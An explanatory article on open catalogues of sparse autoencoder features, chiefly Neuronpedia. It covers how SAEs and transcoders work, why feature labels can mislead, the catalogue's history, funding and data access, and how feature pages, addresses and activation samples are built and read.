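# Open catalogues of sparse autoencoder features: shared labels, shared findings and the problem of versions

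## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and why it needs a label

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components, called features, drawn from many thousands. Some features fire on text about a single bridge, some on text in one alphabet, and some on text with no pattern a reader can easily name. Open catalogues, above all the website Neuronpedia, give each feature a public page with a short label and examples of the text on which it fires.

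Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is a person's or a machine's interpretation of one unit in one SAE. It is easily mistaken for a fact about the language model, but several steps separate that unit from the model.

### Activations and hook points

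A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes lists of numbers for each token. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the main list has 768 entries; in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096. An activation is one of these lists, computed at one point in the model for one token. Researchers also use "activation" to mean how strongly a single feature fires.

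Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. So "the activation at layer 12" is ambiguous without the name of the component. A hook point is the specific layer and component from which one reads activations, and an ordinary SAE works at only one. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three hook points in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP.

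### Why neurons make poor units

The neuron, a single entry in the MLP's list, is the obvious thing to label. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but this seems to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An accurate label for it would have to be nearly as long as that list of inputs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

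The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept registers faintly along the directions of others. This interference stays small when concepts are rare, because they seldom occur together.

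*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this by having a tiny network compress five input properties of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as a small example from Bricken and colleagues shows. In the example, a single neuron can only be on or off, and each of four equally likely contexts calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in one context only, the best achievable prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss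 falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Either way, the neuron is the wrong thing to label, so researchers looked for directions instead.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

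x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec = b_dec + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_M(x) d_M

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, x̂ is its reconstruction, and M is the number of features, which is much larger than n. W_enc is a matrix with M rows; row i is the encoder vector of feature i, the pattern that feature responds to. The M offsets in b_enc set how readily each feature fires. In the simplest case, the function σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so f_i(x), the activation of feature i, is never negative. W_dec is a matrix with M columns; column i, written d_i, is the decoder vector of feature i, the direction in activation space that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The constant b_dec shifts the sum. The full set of features of one trained SAE is its dictionary.

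Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets to make this loss small, on average, over a large stock of activations (8 billion of them for Bricken and colleagues):

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x))

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second adds a penalty for every unit of feature activation, weighted by a positive number λ that the researcher chooses. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, an SAE could reconstruct its input without separating anything. If λ is too high, the SAE loses information.

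An SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every feature strength and doubling the length of every decoder vector. Many researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder vector at one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each feature strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features directly. The TopK rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. Gemma Scope 2 mostly uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, and the penalty depends on how many features exceed their thresholds. These rules affect which features training finds and when they fire, but a feature is still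 a numbered unit with an encoder vector and a decoder vector.

### One activation, worked through

Let the activation be (3, 4), and let the dictionary have three decoder vectors, each of length one: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors, set all offsets to zero, and keep only the largest feature. The encoder multiplies the activation by each vector, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

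- Feature 1: 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3
- Feature 2: 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4
- Feature 3: 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5

These are the pre-activations, the values before the rule for keeping features applies. The rule keeps feature 3, with an activation of 5, and sets the other two to zero. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact reconstruction from one active feature.

Features 1 and 2 together would also rebuild (3, 4) exactly, but their penalty would be 7λ, compared with 5λ for feature 3 alone. If all three features fired, they would sum to (6, 8), twice the target.

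In practice, sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations only approximately. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A catalogue of those features therefore could not cover the remaining variance, which was up to 35% of the total.

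### Numbers without names

One can follow every step of that arithmetic without learning what (0.6, 0.8) stands for. The index 3 doesn't help either, because the order of the features is arbitrary. Swapping features 1 and 3, along with their rows and columns, leaves the reconstruction and the loss unchanged. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) notes that SAEs can learn substantially different features even when they differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random starting point of training.

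A sparse autoencoder can have a low loss even if its features mean nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by filling the space with vectors, but it would have no structure worth studying. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether feature 3 is one of these vectors, lying where an activation happened to be.

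Researchers infer a feature's meaning after training, from the texts on which it fires and from how the model's output changes when they alter it. Bricken and colleagues did this in detail for feature A/1/3450, meaning feature 3450 of dictionary run 1 on their transformer A. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires, and 98% of those where its activation exceeds 5. When they removed the feature's contribution while the model ran, its predictions of Arabic text got worse. This second test adds substantial evidence because the SAE's training uses only activations, not their effect on the output, and so did not guarantee that the two tests would agree.

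Arabic script was also an easy case, as they acknowledge. It occupies known blocks of Unicode, so a program can decide whether a token belongs to it. No comparably simple test exists for text about fantasy games, and most features are closer to that harder case.

A standard SAE does not name its features. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, tried to produce names during training by adding a loss term that pulls each decoder vector towards the nearest token embedding, the vector that represents a vocabulary item at the model's input. That token becomes the feature's name. In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2 small, about 90% of features ended up close to a token, but alignment was limited in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. These names are based on where the decoder vectors lie, so they do not establish whether the features fire on matching text.

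### Concept, direction, feature, label

Much confusion about catalogues comes from running four things together. The Arabic case separates them:

| | What it is | In the example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | A unit of information that recurs across contexts | Arabic script | Nothing that happens to a model |
| Direction | A direction in activation space along which the model encodes the concept | Whatever direction transformer A uses in its MLP | Further training of the language model |
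| Feature | One numbered unit of one dictionary | A/1/3450 | Retraining of the SAE |
| Label | A short text about the feature | "Arabic script" | Anyone who rewrites it |

One concept can correspond to several features. In random samples of Arabic text, A/1/3450 did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", and another feature, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. A third, A/1/3399, fires on the first token of characters that the model's tokeniser splits in two. The concept therefore has at least three features, and the label "Arabic script" would pass for any of them. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer, B, from a different seed, and found in its dictionary a feature, B/1/1334, whose activations correlate with those of A/1/3450 at 0.91. The same label fits B/1/1334 reasonably well, although the model, the activation space and the dictionary are all different.

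A feature is at best an estimate of a direction that the model uses. Barez and colleagues point out that finding a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests does not show that it is the only one. The direction may also encode something people have no word for, since Barez and colleagues do not require a concept to have a natural human description.

Labels tend to describe a feature's strongest activations. The highest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, number 31164353 in the largest dictionary, are nearly all on references to the bridge, but its weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that being able to label a feature does not show that the feature matches a concept people use, or that the label captures its role in the computation.

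Papers use the word "feature" for different things, which makes all this harder. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several of them, including single neurons and linear directions. McDougall and colleagues call the units of an SAE "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that the model is supposed to contain, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes the same distinction. Anthropic's papers and the catalogues call the SAE unit itself a feature. Two people can therefore agree that a model "has an Arabic feature" when one means a concept in the model and the other means a unit of an SAE.

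### Transcoders

Catalogues also hold features from transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. The transcoder developed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) has the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so MLP(x) replaces x in the first term of the loss.

This makes a transcoder useful for tracing circuits, the chains of features through which a model arrives at an output. At a given token, an earlier transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt. Like SAE features, transcoder features have no labels after training, and there are similarly many of them. The Qwen-3 transcoders in *Latent Planning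 Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

### More features than anyone can read

Common dictionary sizes range from 16,384 to 262,144 features for a single hook point. At one minute per feature, a person would need about seven working weeks to label the smaller dictionary and more than two working years to label the larger. Using only small dictionaries would reduce the work, but Google generally recommends widths of 64k or 256k on its *gemma scope 2 4b it* download page.

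The number of features also grows with the number of hook points. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers three hook points in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. At the 16K width alone, that comes to about 1.4 million features, which would take more than eleven years of full-time work to label at one minute each. Some features need no label because they never fire. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, about 65% of features were dead in this way, which still left nearly 12 million.

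Researchers still inspect samples of features by hand. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. A hundred features are enough for a rough comparison of two methods, but a catalogue needs an entry for every feature. The common solution is to show another language model the texts on which a feature fires and ask it for a label. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes this method alongside a map of 16,384 features from Google's first Gemma Scope release.

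## Which open catalogues exist, who runs them and what they hold

A feature catalogue is a public collection with an entry for every feature of a dictionary and a way to find individual features. Each entry includes evidence of when the feature fires, and most also have a label. A catalogue is open if outsiders can both read and copy its entries.

The SAE files behind a catalogue store features as matrices of weights, without a record of what makes each feature fire. *Llama Scope* (2024), for example, released 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B, covering four positions in each of 32 layers at two widths, with about 21 million features in total. Anyone can download files like these from a site such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but to learn what makes a feature fire they would have to run the language model over a large amount of text. Neuronpedia publishes the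 results of that work, and its releases include Llama Scope.

A paper's companion viewer has an entry for each feature, but only for that paper's dictionaries. One example is the Gemma Scope map by Hussein and colleagues, published by the Google group PAIR, which embedded a Neuronpedia demo in the page for readers who want to try steering. Benchmark tables such as SAE Bench have one row per SAE, so readers can use them to rank dictionaries but not to look up individual features.

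### Neuronpedia from 2023 to 2026

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. According to Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), the site used data and code from OpenAI, and an early version was a game in which visitors explained neurons.

Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, the project's old fundraising page, records an early grant of $2,500. By 9 February 2024 all the grants had run out, and Lin was paying for the site himself while asking for $250,000 to cover a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, then funded the project.

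By that time, Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, had trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and he and Lin had put about 295,000 of the SAEs' features online. Lin had then dropped the game and begun hosting SAEs for other researchers. For Google's first Gemma Scope release, Lin's team told Manifund that it planned 40 million feature pages with machine-written labels, more than 130 times as many as for Bloom's SAEs.

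Lin published the site's code and data on 31 March 2025. Neuronpedia then covered 11 models, with over 60 million features and similar units, over 50 million labels and more than 4 terabytes of data. By autumn 2026 the Neuronpedia home page listed 40 models and more than 5 terabytes. The main SAE and transcoder releases come from these contributors:

| Contributor | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 (Gemma Scope) and Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2) |
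| OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University | Llama-3.1-8B (Llama Scope) and a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama 8B |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 (Qwen Scope) |
| EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | Llama-3.1-8B |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 small |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Individual researchers, among them David Chanin, Adam Karvonen and Andy Arditi | Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and 3.5, Olmo 3, gpt-oss-20b and others |

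The current number of features is less certain. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Gemma Scope 2 alone has more than 64 million features across ten Gemma 3 models. Adding these to the 2025 total would give over 120 million, provided no features have been removed since. The home page offers search over only 50 million, so the search probably doesn't cover all of them.

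Coverage is also uneven. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) lists 14 new SAEs, each for a different model and each at a single layer near the middle. Together they have about a million features, less than 2% of the Gemma Scope 2 figure. A researcher can follow a concept through the layers of a Gemma 3 model, but not through those of the two Olmo 3 and three Gemma 4 models on the list, which have only one SAE each.

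### Money, staff and licence

Decode Research, a small non-profit effort, operates Neuronpedia. Its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro Inc., receives donations on its behalf. The home page lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic among the supporters. Anthropic also contributes tools and data, and is one of the main sources of methods in the field the catalogue covers. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) rules out advertising and mentions no plans to make money.

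Few people do this work. When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools, it credited Lin as Neuronpedia's lead and Curt Tigges as Decode's science lead. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, later wrote on Manifund that Tigges had decided to leave. Nanda was sorry to see the main person with a research background go, and welcomed Chanin's interest in joining. Chanin now develops SAELens, Decode's library for training and loading SAEs, and has trained several of the newer dictionaries.

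The code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it as long as they keep the licence notice. Decode says on its donation page that the data is MIT-licensed too.

### Goodfire, OpenInterp and the biological atlases

In September 2024 Goodfire put a chat interface online for Llama-3-8B, with an SAE at layer 19 whose features users could strengthen or suppress. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Anthropic's Claude wrote the labels from examples at many activation levels, including weak ones. Goodfire also filtered out many features it considered harmful, and safety researchers who wanted them had to ask by email.

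According to a notice dated February 2026 at the top of that page, Goodfire has deprecated the interface and the API that let programs query it. The notice gives no new location for the features or labels.

Neuronpedia has one Goodfire release, for a different model. According to its November 2025 newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, Neuronpedia hosts Goodfire's SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with dashboards, machine-written labels and steering. The announcement doesn't make clear whether Goodfire or Neuronpedia generated the labels. Users of the larger model still have a catalogue, but labels cited from the 2024 preview may no longer be available there for readers to check.

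OpenInterp is a newer and much smaller project. Its *Watch language models think* compares Neuronpedia to an encyclopedia, useful for looking things up but a poor place to make discoveries. OpenInterp's developers want to show features firing across a whole response and let users search for a concept in several models at once. Most of this was still on a roadmap for 2026. The preview is a scripted demo about one medical question, with real feature numbers from an SAE on Qwen3.6-27B.

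One feature in that demo has the label "Overconfidence pattern" and an AUROC of 0.54. AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, and guessing gives 0.5, so this result is far too weak to support the label. The developers' criticism of Neuronpedia was also partly out of date. They wrote that circuits were available only as text from Anthropic, but the post list on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, shows a circuit tracer from June 2025. Their claims about funding are better supported. Neuronpedia depends on grants, and OpenInterp hopes to fund its free tools by selling monitoring to companies.

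Catalogues also exist for non-language models. Two atlases cover Geneformer and scGPT, which model gene activity in single cells. These models' tokens stand for genes, so the feature labels describe biological processes.

### Who can add, correct, copy and remove entries

Logged-in Neuronpedia users can label a feature or vote on an existing label. Anyone with a free account and an API key can also upload a vector through Neuronpedia's Python library. Adding a whole dictionary requires help from staff. According to the project's instructions, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, a researcher can generate all the feature pages alone but must then email Lin, because only staff can put the files into the shared storage. Goodfire itself trained its dictionary, generated the labels and decided which features to withhold.

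Staff can also correct labels in bulk. In November 2025 Neuronpedia used a new prompt and newer models to refresh many labels across 26 Gemma Scope dictionaries. Visitors can suggest a different label for one feature at a time.

Anyone can read and copy Neuronpedia's data. The API returns single features and is rate-limited, and Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, ask researchers to download the bulk exports instead of requesting features one at a time. The exports contain top activations, labels and other metadata. At first they covered only part of the site. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes full exports for some SAEs, with others available on request, usually within 48 hours. By November 2025, Neuronpedia said exports were available for all its data.

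Removal is the least complete of these powers. Neuronpedia's terms let contributors have their data deleted by emailing from their registered address. But the terms also allow Neuronpedia to export contributed labels for research, and deleting a label from the site does not delete copies that others have already downloaded.

### What exports, self-hosting and forks protect

Exports are the best protection against what happened at Goodfire. If Neuronpedia closed, anyone with a copy could still read the entries and search the labels. Researchers can also run the website on their own hardware, which lets them load their own dictionaries, keep the results private and continue using a tool after Decode drops it from the main site. That is a real possibility, since the project gave up its original game within a year.

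Forks of Neuronpedia, meaning independent copies of its code, do not back up its data. Ecosyste.ms counted 98 forks in April 2026, but a fork contains only the software, which takes up 24 megabytes, and none of the labels. The catalogue runs to several terabytes. A new local installation starts with an empty database, and its owner has to import each dictionary. The exports sit in Neuronpedia's own cloud storage, so they would survive a shutdown only if someone had downloaded them beforehand.

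Live tests are harder to preserve than text because checking whether a feature fires on a new sentence requires the language model, the SAE and a computer that can run both. The local version supports one server for these tests at a time and starts with none connected. Lin (2026, *Introducing*) released interp-engine, the software that now runs the models behind the site, so the remaining obstacle is mostly hardware. Even on the main site, some entries lack live tests. For example, Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* page, which holds EleutherAI's release, has dashboards but can't run new text.

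Copying doesn't solve the problem of versions either. Papers link to addresses on neuronpedia.org, and a mirror has different ones. A download also doesn't update when the website does. After the November 2025 refresh, a researcher with an older export and a colleague reading the website could find different labels for the same feature.

### Are SAE catalogues still worth building?

Cataloguing features is worthwhile only if the features are useful, and some of the strongest evidence against them is on Neuronpedia. One of its releases, AxBench, is a benchmark from the Stanford NLP Group subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Prompting the model steered it better than SAE features did. SAE features were also worse at detecting a concept than a direction computed by subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

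Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similarly disappointing result in March 2025. Simple linear classifiers trained on activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on SAE features, especially on kinds of data not seen in training, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

Newer methods have since made the case for SAEs harder to make. *ICA Lens* uses a standard statistical technique to look for interpretable directions, and its developers suggest trying it before training a large SAE. The Jacobian lens, which shows the concepts a model represents at a token, was available on Neuronpedia for 36 models in the week of its launch in July 2026. Natural language autoencoders translate activations directly into English. Lin and Chanin warn that these descriptions can contain invented details, so they are not yet a safe replacement for a page of examples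 that a reader can check.

The benchmark results are convincing for the tasks they measure, but in those tasks the researcher already knows which concept to look for. For example, averaging activations on deceptive texts requires a set of such texts. A catalogue is more useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for, such as a researcher who sees an unfamiliar feature active when a model gives a strange answer. AxBench did not test that use. Helping in such cases is a narrower purpose than many people once hoped SAEs would serve, and it depends heavily on whether the labels are right.

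Laboratories have kept releasing dictionaries. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 later in the same year as its negative results, and Alibaba followed with Qwen Scope. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called SAEs "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant that averages over turns of a conversation. These releases show that large developers expect people to use SAEs. They are weaker evidence that SAEs are useful than a benchmark would be, because a laboratory can publish millions of features that nobody learns anything from.

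Decode has meanwhile made Neuronpedia less dependent on SAEs. The site has added attention circuits and a crowdsourced map of tools and papers, described in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). It has also returned to neurons, which it started with. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37. Neurons and attention heads need addresses, examples and search just as SAE features do, so most of the infrastructure would remain useful if researchers abandoned SAEs, but the tens of millions of labels already written for SAE features would be much harder to reuse.

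## How a feature gets its page: address, dashboard and live tests

A newly trained SAE is only a set of weights, and turning it into thousands of readable pages takes several steps. Neuronpedia explains them in the README that accompanies its code, using as a worked example a set of SAEs that David Chanin trained on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

### From weights to a public page

1. The researcher uploads the weights to Hugging Face.
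2. The researcher adds the SAEs to the registry of SAELens, a text file listing the SAEs that the library can load by name.
3. A program called SAEDashboard runs the language model and one SAE over sample text and saves examples and statistics for each feature. This takes between half an hour and a few hours.
4. A guided script converts the results to Neuronpedia's format.
5. Neuronpedia's staff upload the converted files to the site's shared storage.
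6. Someone with administrator rights imports the files into a Neuronpedia database, and the pages appear. Anyone can do this for a copy of the site on their own computer, but the public database belongs to Decode.

The registry entry connects the weights to a place in the model and an address on the website. For the first SAE in Chanin's set, it contains:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
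| Set | gemma-2-2b-res-matryoshka-dc | A unique name for the whole set |
| Model | gemma-2-2b | The language model |
| Repository | Chanin's repository on Hugging Face | Where the weights are |
| SAE ID | blocks.0.hook_resid_post | The hook point: the residual stream after layer 0 |
| Path | standard/blocks.0.hook_resid_post | The folder inside the repository |
| L0 | 40 | The average number of active features per token |
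| Neuronpedia | gemma-2-2b/0-matryoshka-res-dc | The address on the website |

The researcher chooses that address before any page exists, and must use the same name again when running SAEDashboard.

The dashboard run and the conversion are mostly automatic, but people still have to write the registry entry, choose the sample text and arrange the upload. Researchers can also start by filling in a form. According to Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs*, staff reply within 72 hours, and the process is "somewhat manual". In March 2025, Lin listed automatic generation and upload as future work, and the upload was still manual in April 2026.

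Neuronpedia's pages are made with *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024), an adaptation of SAEVis, which Callum McDougall wrote to replicate Anthropic's feature visualisations. This is why they look much like the ones in Anthropic's papers.

One feature page on the site is labelled "references to API endpoints". The label matches the tokens that, according to Neuronpedia, the feature promotes most: "endpoint", "endpoints" and their capitalised variants.

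### What the address contains

Every SAE on Neuronpedia has an ID. The documentation page *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the format as MODEL@LAYER-DESCRIPTION-AUTHOR. For example, GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB is the SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Adding a number to the ID identifies one feature. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* gives the full form as MODEL@SAE:INDEX, and the feature's web address has the same three parts separated by slashes.

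Neuronpedia groups SAEs into SAE sets, and sets into releases. An SAE set contains SAEs that use the same method and the same kind of hook point in different layers. RES-JB, for example, is a set of 12 SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 small. A release contains one or more sets and usually accompanies a paper. The release P70D-SM has one set each for the attention output, the MLP and the residual stream.

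Newer names don't follow the format closely. In 16-gemmascope-res-16k, the 16 is the layer and "res" is the residual stream, but the last part is the width of the dictionary instead of an author's initials. The name leaves out sparsity. To learn that this SAE averages 78 active features per token, a reader has to find the Hugging Face path ending in "average_l0_78" in the page's configuration box. The ID in Decode Research's *SAELens* may leave out sparsity too. For example, a layer 12 SAE from the same family loads under the ID "layer_12/width_16k/canonical".

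Layer numbers can also be misread. Most residual-stream SAEs on the site read activations after the layer in their name, but Bloom's 6-RES-JB reads them before layer 6, as Neuronpedia records in the configuration. The residual stream just before layer 6 is identical to the one just after layer 5, so anyone comparing 6-RES-JB with another "layer 6" SAE for GPT-2 small may be off by one layer. An address also has no date or version number, which matters once labels change.

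### Reading one page

Neuronpedia's page for feature 12316 of 16-gemmascope-res-16k is a good first example because most of its parts agree. A breadcrumb trail at the top lists the release (Gemma Scope), the model, the set, the SAE and the index, in that order. Three labels appear below it, which different language models wrote from the feature's examples: "references to maximum and minimum values, particularly in data-related contexts", "The token 'max'" and "maximum limits and properties". The model's name and the labelling method appear beside each label.

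**Top activations.** Most of a dashboard is sample passages on which the feature fired strongly, with the firing tokens highlighted. Readers can view each passage as a snippet or in full.

**Activation density** is the share of sampled tokens on which the feature fired, here 0.054%. The sample had 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, so the feature fired on roughly 2,500 of them. The top examples are the strongest few of these, and the weaker ones may look different, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

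**Promoted and suppressed tokens.** The page lists ten tokens that the feature makes more likely as the next token and ten that it makes less likely. The promoted ones include " Max" (1.16), " MAX" (1.09) and "getMax" (1.02). The suppressed ones, such as "AssemblyCompany" and "loin", have no obvious connection to one another. EleutherAI uses the standard calculation for such lists in its labelling software:

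effect of feature i on token t = u_t · d_i

Here d_i is the feature's decoder vector and u_t is the row for token t in the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The calculation uses only weights, so it needs no sample text. It measures only the feature's direct effect on the output. Gemma 2 2B has nine more layers after layer 16, and any of them could change the feature's overall effect.

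**Similar features.** The page lists the features whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to this feature's vector. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the small dictionary from earlier, features 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.8, and features 1 and 3 have 0.6. A very similar feature is worth opening because it may cover cases where this one doesn't fire.

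The **Configuration** box covers both the SAE and the text sample behind the dashboard, and their settings can differ. The SAE has a context size of 1,024 tokens, but the dashboard's prompts were only 128 tokens long. If the feature ever responds to something 500 tokens back, none of the examples can show it.

A feature may not promote the same words it responds to. Neuronpedia's label for feature 975 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B is about search-related words in database queries and article searches. But the ten tokens the feature suppresses most are all forms of "search" or "searchable", while the tokens it promotes include "refining", "Boolean" and "advanced". The feature plausibly fires where the text has already mentioned a search and makes words about narrowing that search more likely. Someone who read only the label and strengthened the feature to make the model write "search" more often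 might make it write the word less often.

### How much text is behind a page

A rare feature gets examples only if the sample is large enough, and sample sizes vary widely. For a Llama Scope feature in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or 3,145,728 tokens in total. For a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder feature in Gemma 3 4B, it used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, or 121,930,240 tokens in total, about 39 times as many.

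If a feature fires on a share p of all tokens and the sample has N tokens, the expected number of firings is Np. If each token is an independent draw, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^N, or approximately e^(−Np).

| The feature fires once in | Expected firings, 3.1 million tokens | Chance of none | Expected firings, 122 million tokens | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 31 | close to 0 | 1,219 | close to 0 |
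| 1 million tokens | 3.1 | 4% | 122 | close to 0 |
| 10 million tokens | 0.31 | 73% | 12 | below 0.001% |
| 100 million tokens | 0.03 | 97% | 1.2 | 30% |

A feature that fires once per million tokens would have about three examples on the Llama Scope page, too few to tell a pattern from a coincidence. It would have about 122 with the Gemma Scope 2 sample.

The table is optimistic because real firings cluster. One article about a rare beetle might activate a beetle feature twenty times, while thousands of other documents never activate it. This makes an empty page more likely than the formula implies, and three firings may all come from one document.

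The Llama Scope feature has a density of 0.005%, or about 157 firings, so it is not that rare. The Gemma Scope 2 feature has a listed density of 0.000%, which could mean as many as 600 firings because the page rounds to three decimal places. But the page also lists no known activations for it. If we again treat tokens as independent, zero firings in 122 million tokens gives us about 95% confidence that the feature fires less than once per 41 million tokens of similar text. It could be dead, or it could respond to something the sample didn't contain.

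This silent feature still has a list of promoted tokens, including " warms", " prognosis" and " earbuds", because that list comes from the weights alone. Neuronpedia rightly gives the feature no label. In an older entry, for feature 24 in layer 2 of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, Neuronpedia has a label by GPT-4 Turbo that begins with "Nothing" and adds that the neuron "does not activate for any part of the given text". That label describes only the examples GPT-4 Turbo received, not what the feature does on other text.

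### The choice of text

A larger sample is not always more representative. The README recommends usually taking sample text from the model's training dataset. The Llama Scope page used SlimPajama, a broad collection dominated by web text. The Gemma Scope 2 page used lmsys and oasst1, two collections of conversations with AI assistants. Conversations suit a model tuned for chat. But a feature for legal citations would probably fire less often in them than in court opinions, so its page would make it look rarer than it is.

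Densities from different releases are therefore hard to compare. Neuronpedia gives 0.073% for a Gemma 3 27B feature labelled "levels of impact, difficulty, value" and 0.054% for the "max" feature in Gemma 2 2B. The first figure is a share of chat tokens, and the second is a share of tokens from the Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, books and code. We can't tell from these figures which feature would fire more often if both models were run on the same text.

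The clearest case is a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. When Lin and colleagues prepared its dashboards in April 2026, ordinary Python datasets gave top activations that nobody could interpret. The comments, variable names and strings in those datasets were full of words the model had never seen in training. After the team removed or replaced the unfamiliar strings, the new dashboards were easier to interpret. A researcher who saw only the first set might have blamed the model for a problem in the sample.

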